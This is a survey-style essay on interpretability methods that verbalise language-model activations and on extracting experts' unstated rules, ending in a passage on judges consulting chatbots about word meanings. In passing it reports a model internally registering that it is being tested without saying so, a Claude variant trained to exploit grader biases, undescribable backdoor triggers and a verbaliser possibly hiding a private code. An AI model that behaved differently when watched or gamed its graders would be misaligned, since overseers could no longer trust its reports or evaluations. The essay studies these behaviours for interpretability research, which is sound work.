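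A verbaliser could in theory get a high score by hiding a private code in its wording. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the words mean.

The verbaliser's descriptions are still often wrong. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. The descriptions were right about general themes more often than about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The share of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training, even as the rebuilt activations got closer to the originals.

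Despite these errors, the descriptions have led to discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user brought up vodka and long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers then found training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. They probably wouldn't have thought to ask an oracle whether the model represented this user as Russian, and if they had, the question would have suggested an answer.

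They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognises when someone is testing it. For each transcript, they took descriptions of the model's internal state at 50 random tokens and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. So a model can encode a distinction between tests and real use without stating it, although someone still has to establish that "being tested" is the right name for that distinction.

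### Whether the description adds anything to the text

An exact copy of the text would make an almost perfect description, because the reconstructor contains the model's first layers and could compute the activation again. But we would learn nothing from it about how the model had interpreted the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalisers sometimes quote the input but can't copy all of it, because the training texts were longer than the limit on descriptions. They also concede that a model given the full text would probably do well on all the tasks they used to measure how informative the descriptions were.

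Karvonen and colleagues recount that Li and colleagues (2025) had raised this worry about earlier verbalisers and tested them with questions whose answers were not in the text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented biographies, showed it only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the verbalisers about her favourite food. The verbalisers did not do significantly better than chance.

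The biographies were not public, so Karvonen and colleagues wrote their own for 100 invented people. On open models, their oracles answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for models without the training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracles scored 35 per cent. These scores are low, but the activations may not have held much more information, since probes scored only 25 per cent on a related set of biographies. The verbalisers therefore seem to recover some information that is not in the text, but only a little in this test.

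Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried vectors that no text had produced. They used the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for four open models and a standard set of word analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". For each analogy they recorded the activations of the first three words and computed

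$$v=h(\text{king})-h(\text{man})+h(\text{woman})$$

Then they gave $v$ to the verbaliser and checked whether its description contained "queen". Across 30,176 such combinations, the descriptions contained the fourth word 80 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and almost never contained the subtracted word. Some third words might be enough to produce the fourth on their own, so the researchers also looked at only the analogies where a description of the third word never contained the fourth. In these cases, the description of the combined vector still contained the fourth word 77 to 82 per cent of the time.

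Copying the input cannot explain this result, because the combined vector has no input to copy. But a verbaliser is a language model whose training text often mentioned kings, queens, countries and capitals. It may recognise the parts of a familiar analogy and complete it without mentioning those parts. This experiment doesn't show whether it would do as well with a relation that has no common name.

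### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good score shows only that a description is sufficient to recover the activation. The description may still be wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of apologetic words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, the error might be 30 out of 100 whether the part about softening bad news is kept, deleted, or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. All three versions would then score 0.7, though only one explains the state correctly.

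A test of single claims supports part of this argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and found that deleting a true claim reduced the accuracy of the rebuilt activations more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim that was related to the text also reduced accuracy more than deleting an irrelevant one. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the score rewards closeness, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. All the deleted claims were about the text the model was reading, so the test provides no evidence about claims describing what the model was thinking or planning.

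One reply is that researchers can check a description by acting on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The descriptions at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited one to turn the rabbit into a mouse, "habit" into "house" and the carrots into cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results, and added it to the model's activation $h$ at the line break:

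$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a large enough $\alpha$ the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its commonest endings. The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd. When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description, nothing changed.

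Adding a vector that came from the word "mouse" might make a model say "mouse" even if it had planned to say something else. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's internal state and added the resulting difference between vectors. The model gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had a smaller effect. The edit did not tell the model to prefer odd numbers, so the description seems to have captured something that influences the choice. However, the behaviour in this set-up is fragile, and the researchers could not readily reproduce it in the public version of the model.

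Šekrst and Geld accept these results but deny that they validate the score. They argue that the change in the model's behaviour tested the description, and that a misleading description of the same state would have scored just as well before that test. They add that the vector may have acted like telling the model in a prompt that even numbers are penalised, in which case the state need not be a belief about rewards. They object to the evidence on testing for a similar reason. A state that detects artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark would also respond more strongly to tests than to real conversations, and less strongly to more realistic tests.

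They propose using the method from the couplet as a routine check on each explanatory claim. A researcher would edit the claim and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

The objection also matters for fine distinctions. Suppose a verbaliser described the activation for "Bart unclosed the box" as "an unusual verb form, odd because closing does not attach one thing to another". The first half of the description would help the reconstructor find the activation. The second half would begin to state a rule, but the score might not depend on it. We could still test the rule, without knowing what the activation does inside the model, by checking whether people who are given the rule get better at predicting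 which other verbs sound odd.

### What a model is poised to say

The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced, needs no second model that might invent things. It measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either next or later on. A small change to an activation alters everything the model computes from it. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with the rate at which each number in a later activation changes as each number in the earlier one does. The researchers computed such tables for a thousand texts and averaged them into a single table for each layer $\ell$:

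$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the activation and $t'$ is that position or any later one. The second formula multiplies an activation by the table, then applies the model's usual last steps. These steps rescale the result, use the table $W_U$ to score every token, and turn the scores into shares that add up to 1.

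Averaging across texts separates what an activation stands for from effects specific to one text. Suppose pushing activations in a certain direction raises the score of "Texas" by 3, 2 and 4 in three texts, and changes the score of "the" by 9, −9 and 0. The averages are 3 and 0, so the lens associates this direction with "Texas".

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens listed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The lens works best in the middle layers. Its lists are mostly noise in about the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they just show the next word.

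Only a few of the directions that the lens links to words are strongly active at any moment, and most of what the model represents lies outside them. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can account for. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many inferences automatically, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare this with a theory of the brain in which a small "global workspace" holds whatever a person can report and reason about, while most processing happens outside it.

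If this is right, fluent use of language doesn't depend on the J-space, the part of the activation that is ready to be put into words. A feel for which verbs take "un-" is part of fluency, so it might not depend on the J-space either. Researchers could test this by suppressing the J-space and checking whether the model still ranks those verbs as people do.

Content outside the J-space may still be expressible in words, because the basic lens recognises only concepts that fit in a single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "black hole", for which the lens may show only "black". Averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" wouldn't help, because "hole black" would have the same average. The paper's method uses the lens's top tokens as first words and has the model complete them into candidate phrases. It then puts each phrase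 into a fixed prompt, records the resulting activations, and ranks the phrases by how closely these match the original activation.

The researchers tested the method on 2,400 sentences for each of five models. Each sentence prompted the model for something related to an indirectly described concept, such as the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The right phrase was among the top ten candidates in at least one of the middle layers for 36.6 per cent of the sentences, or 54.5 per cent with R-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the success rate rose to between 80 and 99 per cent, depending on the model and the lens. The method is therefore much better at picking out a supplied phrase than at generating one, which is a serious limitation if nobody knows the phrase in advance.

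Gong and colleagues also swapped one concept for another inside the models. The answer that fitted the new concept entered the model's top ten in 28 to 61 per cent of trials, compared with less than 5 per cent for random directions. In another example, the same words were sarcastic in one conversation and sincere in the other. "Humour or irony" ranked 3rd in Llama 3.1 8B's activation for the sarcastic version and 4,930th for the sincere one. Because the words don't change, such a case can show whether a model goes beyond telltale words. But the researchers chose this single example as an illustration, and it involves a distinction that English already has a word for.

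### New words for a model's concepts

Both lenses return only existing words and phrases. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had objected to that restriction in a position paper, *We can't understand AI using our existing vocabulary* (2025). They proposed giving a model new words, a method they called neologism learning. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues then tested the method on Google's Gemma 3 4B in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025).

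To teach a new word, the researchers add it to the model's vocabulary and write prompts that end with "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap. Each prompt comes with a response $y^{+}$ that has the intended quality, such as flattery, and an ordinary response $y^{-}$. Everything in the model stays fixed except the new word's embedding $E_c$, which training adjusts to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x,y^{+},y^{-})\right]$$

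where $x$ is the prompt and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model favours $y^{+}$ over $y^{-}$. The researchers then ask the model what the word means. No one has shown it a definition, so its reply depends on how an otherwise unchanged model interprets the new embedding.

To check the reply, they replace the new word with the description in fresh prompts and measure whether the answers change in the same way. This is close to a test of articulation, because the description has to work for a reader who has not seen the examples. The table gives the results as a percentage of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples, so 0 means no effect and 100 means a full match. A score above 100 means the answers went further than the examples.

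| Quality of the answers | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did nearly as well as the words themselves, but a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote them from Gemma's answers to 12 questions about each word. The answers may themselves have had the quality that the word referred to. If Gemma replied to every question in one sentence, Gemini could infer what the word meant even if Gemma never said so. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

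A description can also produce the right behaviour without being a good definition. The one for wrong answers scored 127 per cent, and it included instructions to reply with a randomly selected word or a random string of characters. Anyone who followed it would give wrong answers without learning what separates a wrong answer from a right one.

Some descriptions can guide a model even though they mean nothing to people. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word it had learned for one-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. Gemma conveyed the concept to another model but not to people, by the usual test of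 whether a listener can apply it.

The qualities in the table all have ordinary names. Hewitt and colleagues also taught Gemma a word for a quality that people can't readily describe: being an answer to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when given the word, but only 28 per cent when given five examples instead. Much of the word's meaning may have been "short", because 63 per cent of these answers were also short. When the researchers asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, only 4 per cent were short, and the share of probable ones fell to 24 per cent. That is still more than the 10 per cent they got by asking for numbers alone, so the word's embedding seems to convey something besides brevity, though it is not known what.

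### What no sentence recovers

If an autoencoder explains 0.7 of the variance in a model's activations, its sentences do not recover the other 0.3. Some of this may be noise that doesn't affect anything the model does, and some may be the fine distinction we were looking for. The score measures only how much of the activation is missing, so we can't use it to determine whether the missing part matters.

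A distinction may contribute very little to the variance. In the earlier example, hateful tweets differed from the rest by 4 in just one of 1,000 numbers, each with a variance of 1. If the two kinds of tweet are equally common, the distinction accounts for

$$\frac{(4/2)^2}{1000+(4/2)^2}=\frac{4}{1004}\approx 0.4\%$$

of the variance. A description could leave it out entirely and still score 0.99, although a probe could use that one number to sort about 98 per cent of the cases correctly.

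Researchers could also use a probe to test whether the descriptions preserve the distinction. They would train it on the original activations and then run it on those rebuilt from the descriptions. If its accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 50, the descriptions would have lost the distinction. If its accuracy stayed high, some part of the wording would be preserving the distinction, and the researchers could delete one claim after another to find out which.

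The existing results leave both possibilities open. One test measured how well descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations supported classification, and the score rose only from 83 to 86 per cent during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the missing information may not be in the activation, that the test may be noisy, or that the information would be hard for even a perfect verbaliser to put into words. They add that a model with a planted backdoor, which makes it misbehave when a certain trigger appears, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations.

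The descriptions also depend on which layer researchers choose, since each autoencoder reads only one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers. An autoencoder reading a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that explicitly mentioned those biases. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The verbalisers had also learned what to write about from Claude's summaries, which may make them more likely to report themes that already have names.

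Words may not be the best medium for every concept, and other researchers have taught grandmasters chess concepts from a machine by showing them positions. But existing methods are enough to test a verbaliser on a distinction that people can't state. Blasi Núñez and colleagues have shown that autoencoders can describe differences between activations, including some between a model and its fine-tuned version. A researcher could average a model's activations for verbs that take "un-", subtract the average for verbs that don't, and have a verbaliser describe the result. People who had read only that description would then rate new verbs. If they predicted other speakers' ratings better than people who had read Whorf or Horn did, the description would have captured something that linguists had not put into words.

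## Putting expert judgement into words

Experts often can't explain their decisions, but an outsider who studies a record of those decisions may find a rule the experts never stated. Researchers did this by hand before language models existed, and one of their best-known cases involves newly hatched chicks.

### The chick sexers' rule

Egg producers have no use for male chicks, so hatcheries separate the sexes within a day of hatching. Professional sexers look at a bump the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent and sort about 1,000 birds an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that the sexers claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

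Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They asked him to circle the critical area in each of 18 pictures, then compared those areas themselves and found a bump that was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of this difference. Some sexers had come close to stating it by describing males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none of them remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live birds while experts checked the results.

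Students and staff at two universities then sorted the pictures without help. Those at one university spent about a minute reading a page of instructions and sorted the pictures again in a new order, and their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. Those at the other sorted them again without instructions, and their accuracy fell from 59 to 54.1 per cent. Five professionals scored 72 per cent on the same pictures. The instructed novices also tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals did. Across pictures, the correlation between the novices' accuracy and the professionals' rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 after it, which suggests that both were using much the same cue.

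The novices had not become better sexers than the professionals. The pictures showed many rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can squeeze the bump to see its shape more clearly. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type is, the novices' expected accuracy was 65.3 per cent before instruction and 89.8 per cent after it. If errors are equally common for both sexes, the mutual information between the novices' answers and the chicks' sex rose from 0.07 to 0.52 bits, out of a possible 1 bit. For a professional who is right 98 per cent of the time, the figure is 0.86 bits. The comparison between pictures and live birds is rough, but a minute of reading seems to have given the novices over half the information in the professionals' judgements.

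Much of the skill could be put into words, although it had seemed impossible to do so. Some of the rest may still not fit a general rule. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that for the rare types, where the shape of the bump misleads, sexers match the bird to instances they remember. They thought an album of such instances might teach these types much faster than waiting for them to turn up, but it would teach by showing examples rather than stating a rule.

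### Steps from 320 tutoring conversations

Carlson supplied the judgements and two psychologists found the rule. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave the psychologists' task to GPT-4o. They used 700 maths tutoring conversations with pupils in the first five grades, which Wang and colleagues had published earlier. Each conversation ends with a pupil's mistake and comes with two replies, one from the original novice tutor and one that an expert teacher wrote afterwards. In one conversation, the problem is that Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the pupil answers that Mike has ten left. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point. The expert also praised the attempt, but then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

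Wang and colleagues had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned the interviews into a three-step guide. A tutor infers the type of error, chooses a strategy, and identifies the intention behind it, with a list of options at each step. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, including both replies, and asked it to extract the decisions that experts make before they respond. One version of its answer had eight steps:

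1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the pupil's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give a corrective example.
6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check for understanding.
8. End with positive reinforcement.

For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one guide without seeing any conversations, and another from the conversations with at most three steps. The researchers tested all the guides in two studies. In the first, GPT-4o replied to the mistakes in 122 new conversations while following one guide or none. It then scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the researchers averaged the three scores. In the second, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths read one guide or none, saw three worked examples, and replied to five mistakes each. The researchers measured the gap between the expert's and the novice's scores for the same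 mistake, using only usefulness and caring.

| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: points above no guide | Novices' replies: points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, no conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, conversations, no limit | 0.72 | −0.09 |

GPT-4o scored 0.246 points higher with the steps from the conversations than with the interview guide, and novices scored 0.517 points higher. Novices who followed the steps scored about as well as the experts, although the uncertainty ranges from 0.78 points above the experts to 0.61 points below.

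Half a point is small compared with the variation between replies. In an analysis without other controls, the choice of guide explained about 1 per cent of the variation in the gap. Each group of novices also read only one version of its guide. When GPT-4o had written the guide, the researchers picked that version from ten. The second study therefore compares five particular treatments, and another of GPT-4o's ten versions might have done better or worse.

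### What the extracted steps added

The overall score in the first study is a plain average, so we can split the advantage over the interview guide into the differences in caring, sounding human and usefulness:

$$\frac{0.448+0.119+0.170}{3}\approx 0.246$$

Caring accounts for about 60 per cent of the total. The difference in usefulness is too small to distinguish from chance. Among the novices, caring differed by 0.818 points, and usefulness again showed no clear difference.

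The wording of the guides helps explain this result. Two of GPT-4o's eight steps call for encouragement, and one puts it at the start of the reply. The interview guide lists encouragement only as one of 11 options under strategy, and motivating the pupil as one of 11 under intention, so a novice could follow it faithfully without encouraging anyone.

Yet GPT-4o didn't need the experts' replies to suggest encouragement, because the steps it wrote without any conversations also mentioned the pupil's confidence and a supportive tone. Novices who read those steps were no more caring than those who read the interview guide. Cho and colleagues suspect that the advice came too late in the list and was too vague. About 60 per cent of replies written with the conversation-based steps opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent of replies written with the other set. "Begin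 by acknowledging the effort" is easier to carry out than "consider the student's confidence". GPT-4o put familiar advice into more usable words, which is a real gain in articulation, but it didn't discover a hidden rule.

Cho and colleagues also tested published advice, giving GPT-4o two sets of general tutoring tips from university websites in place of the steps it had drawn from conversations. The overall scores were not significantly different, and one set, from a page on positive ways of correcting students, produced more caring replies than the steps did. Caring was the biggest difference between GPT-4o's guide and the interview guide, so that part of expert tutoring was already on the web.

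The comparison also gives the best evidence that the conversations helped. GPT-4o's steps produced replies that were 0.40 and 0.60 points more useful than those produced with the two sets of general tips. When GPT-4o could search all 420 training conversations instead of reading 320 of them in its prompt, the resulting steps also beat both sets of tips overall. Writing tips did worse than the steps even after the researchers swapped in mathematical vocabulary.

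Cho and colleagues also varied the number of conversations to check that GPT-4o was learning and not just copying a style. When it wrote the guide from one to three conversations, the resulting replies scored near or below the experts' replies. With more conversations, the scores rose above the experts' and then levelled off. But a guide written without any conversations had also led to a higher average than the experts', so a few examples seem to have made the guide worse, and part of the later rise only made up for that.

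### Whether the model explained the experts

The study's title claims more than either experiment tests. The experts' replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than GPT-4o's replies without any guide, while replies that followed GPT-4o's steps scored 0.675 points higher than the experts'. Perhaps GPT-4o tutors better in writing than the experts do, or perhaps the scoring favours qualities that experts don't bother with in a short message. Either way, a high score shows that a guide leads to replies the scorer rates highly, not that the guide describes how the experts think.

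A better test would measure whether people who read the steps can predict what an expert will do. In the cookie example, the expert and the novice both praised the pupil, so praise does not distinguish them. The expert also chose a drawing over a hint or a question. GPT-4o's guide recommends an example or analogy, probing questions and a clear explanation, and the interview guide lists several strategies. Neither explains how to choose among them for a particular pupil and mistake, and most of the tacit knowledge probably lies in that choice.

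Two checks give some support to GPT-4o's scoring. Eight people with experience of tutoring maths rated 40 of the replies, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4o's scores. Agreement was higher for caring (0.79) than for usefulness (0.54), so this check best supports the result on caring, which was already the clearest. But 40 replies, spread over novices, experts and several guides, are too few to confirm a difference of a quarter of a point between two guides. A second model, Grok 4 Fast, scored the replies from both studies and gave similar results, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o's scores were simply biased towards its own style. Neither study measured whether pupils learned more.

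The experts also had a harder task than GPT-4o. GPT-4o read 320 mistakes with the experts' answers beside the novices', whereas the interview guide was a classification based on conversations with four people. If an interviewer had asked the same four people for eight concrete instructions to a beginner, the tutors might well have suggested "start by saying something kind". A person could also have read the 320 conversations, much as Biederman and Shiffrar studied the areas Carlson had circled. Without either comparison, we can't attribute the difference to the experts' inability to explain themselves.

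Results with other models are mixed. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the whole first study, the guide written from conversations again beat the interview guide. But it was not significantly better than the guide each model wrote without conversations, so reading the experts' conversations had no detectable benefit. With the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the interview guide beat every guide the model wrote. The study therefore supports the more modest claim that a capable model can quickly write a guide that beginners find easier to use than one particular guide based on interviews.

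### Preferences that raters did not explain

Training chat models produces a much larger record of unexplained judgements. Developers show people two replies to the same prompt and record which one they prefer, but usually not why. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched such data for features that nobody had specified beforehand. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set, then reconstructs the embedding from them. Because only a few features are active for any one text, each is more likely to correspond to something a reader can recognise.

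Researchers can then test which features predict people's choices. A simple way to do this is to give each feature $k$ a weight $w_k$ and compare its strength $z_k$ in replies A and B:

$$P(\text{A preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_k w_k\,(z_k(A)-z_k(B))}}$$

If reply A contains one more unit of joking than the other reply and they are otherwise identical, a weight of 1 means that people prefer A 73 per cent of the time, and a weight of −1 means that they prefer it 27 per cent of the time. The sign of the weight shows whether a group of raters likes joking, even if none of them has mentioned it.

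Movva and colleagues found that raters' preferences differed between settings. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while the people who rated replies for two research collections disfavoured them. Visitors to LMArena, a website where people vote on anonymous models' replies, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When the researchers reversed the labels on such harmful examples, safety improved by 37 per cent without reducing general performance, so this preference affected what a model learns from the data. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, between five and ten plain-language concepts accounted for much of the predictable preference in each of six collections.

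The raters hadn't named these features, but jokes, informality and refusals are all ordinary concepts. The method favours such concepts because it looks for features that people can interpret. Preferences that depend on subtler qualities are more likely to be among those the named features fail to predict. A feature may also merely correlate with the real reason for a choice. For example, people might prefer replies with headings because those replies tend to be longer and more careful.

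Descriptions can also be too broad to state a distinction. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o read the texts that activated each feature of a reward model, a model that scores replies as human raters would. It described one feature associated with preferred replies as ethical considerations, including privacy, respect and responsible communication. Because this description only names a subject, a rater could not use it to choose between two replies about privacy.

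*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) came closer to testing whether judgement can be put into words. It compressed people's choices into a short list of written principles and checked how well a language model could reconstruct the choices from the principles alone. The tutoring data would allow the same check, since it includes a novice's reply and an expert's reply to every mistake. If readers given GPT-4o's eight steps picked out the expert's reply more often than readers given the interview guide, the steps would have captured more than the guide of what makes the experts' replies different.

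### Chess concepts without words

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. AlphaZero could not be interviewed as a human expert can, because it is not a language model and has no words to describe a plan. It was not trained on chess books or commentary, so there was no reason to expect its concepts to match those that players have names for.

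Schut and colleagues looked for these concepts as directions in AlphaZero's activations, somewhat as Lepori and colleagues did for plausible and implausible events. They used convex optimisation to find the directions. For some concepts, they searched for a vector on which AlphaZero's chosen line of play scored higher at every step than worse lines it had considered. They preferred vectors with as few non-zero entries as possible. They kept a concept only if another version of the network could learn it from example positions and it seemed to be missing from human games.

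Four chess grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they studied positions with AlphaZero's moves and calculations. When they tried new positions afterward, all four did better than they had at first. The researchers note that teaching through puzzles avoids the need for a shared language between people and the machine. Nobody had to say what the concepts were, so the experiment is evidence that a distinction can be conveyed without being stated. Examples don't always work this well. Five examples brought out less of an unnamed quality in Gemma than a specially trained word did.

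The grandmasters might have improved for another reason. The study had only four players and describes no comparison group that solved the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The players may have improved with practice, or the later positions may have been easier for them. They may also have learned that the answer is usually a move no human would normally consider, which would help on every puzzle even if they had not grasped a particular concept. Biederman and Shiffrar could rule out practice because one of their groups sorted the chicks twice without instruction and did no better the second time.

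## Courts that ask models for the ordinary meaning of words

Judges often have to decide whether a word covers a borderline case, and some have begun to ask language models for help. American courts usually give an undefined word in a statute or contract its ordinary meaning, the one competent speakers would give it. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as suggesting that the most useful method would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. In practice, judges rely on dictionaries and their own sense of the language. But dictionaries mostly describe a word's typical uses, and lawsuits tend to arise over unusual ones.

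### A trampoline in the ground

James Snell, a contractor, installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. When Snell was sued over a child's injury, his insurer refused to cover him. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the insurer because Snell had stated in his application that he did not install recreational equipment. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed, but wrote a separate opinion about the hours he had spent on the word "landscaping" before the court decided the case on the application.

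The dictionaries had not helped Newsom much. If landscaping has to be natural, paths and accent lights don't count. If it has to improve how the land looks, regrading a garden to keep water out of the basement doesn't count, although Newsom had once regraded his own and thought of it as landscaping. Photographs of the trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him, but he "couldn't articulate why", and he did not want to decide the case on gut instinct.

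One of his clerks asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It defined the word as altering the visible features of an area of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and gave examples such as planting trees and installing paths, fences and water features. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and it answered yes. Google's Bard gave a similar definition, but answered that whether the trampoline counts depends on how broadly one defines the word, and that there is no right or wrong answer.

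ChatGPT's definition covers both the paths and the regraded garden. But it also covers digging a swimming pool, and it doesn't explain why the trampoline had struck Newsom as something else. Either his impression differed from that of other speakers, or the definition left out what he was responding to.

Newsom argued for consulting models mainly because ordinary meaning depends on how people use language, and models learn from an enormous record of that use. He noted that GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on more than 400 billion words, from novels and dissertations to comment threads. He considered surveys impractical for courts, and worried that researchers who count word uses in collections of text have too much discretion over which texts to include. He also acknowledged that models make things up and may miss the speech of people who write little online. When he asked ChatGPT about "toboggan",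 it described only the sled, although in parts of the United States the word can also mean a stocking cap.

He proposed using models only alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools. In hindsight, he thought a judge should ask a model for a definition rather than whether a trampoline qualifies. That keeps the decision with the judge, but the judge must still work out whether a trampoline fits the definition, which was the difficult part.

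### Thirty definitions of "physically restrained"

A few months later Newsom tried a slightly more systematic approach in *United States v. Deleon*, another case before the Eleventh Circuit (2024). Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" a victim. Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for its ordinary meaning ten times each, each time in a new conversation.

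The answers varied in length and in their examples, but they consistently described bodily contact or a physical object such as handcuffs. Newsom came to see the variation as an advantage. He argued that people on the street would also phrase their answers differently, and that what those answers had in common would be the ordinary meaning.

However, ten answers from one model cannot replace answers from ten speakers, as the study of emotion labels showed. The common core of the answers also settles only undisputed cases such as handcuffs, while the court had to decide whether pointing a gun at someone physically restrains them. The models' answers varied more on such details. One of Claude's answers included blocking someone's path, which a gunman can do without touching anyone. An answer from an OpenAI model set to temperature zero, by contrast, distinguished physical measures from "verbal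 commands or psychological tactics".

Judges disagreed about the same phrase. Judge Rosenbaum, in her own opinion in *Deleon*, counted at least five other federal appeals courts that require more than a pointed gun and a command, and four that read the phrase as broadly as the Eleventh Circuit does. Part of the disagreement is about the guidelines, since a broad reading would lengthen the sentence for nearly every armed robbery. But the thirty definitions were similar, and nothing in them showed that competent readers disagreed about how to apply the phrase.

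### Two questions about one car

Judges in *Ross v. United States* (D.C. Court of Appeals, 2025) used ChatGPT to test what counts as common knowledge, not what a word means. Niya Ross had left her dog in a parked car for over an hour when it was about 98 degrees Fahrenheit (37 degrees Celsius) outside. The court overturned her animal cruelty conviction because prosecutors had not proved that this dog suffered or would have suffered. Judge Deahl, who dissented, asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in those conditions was harmful. It gave him an unequivocal yes, and gave each of his three clerks the same answer.

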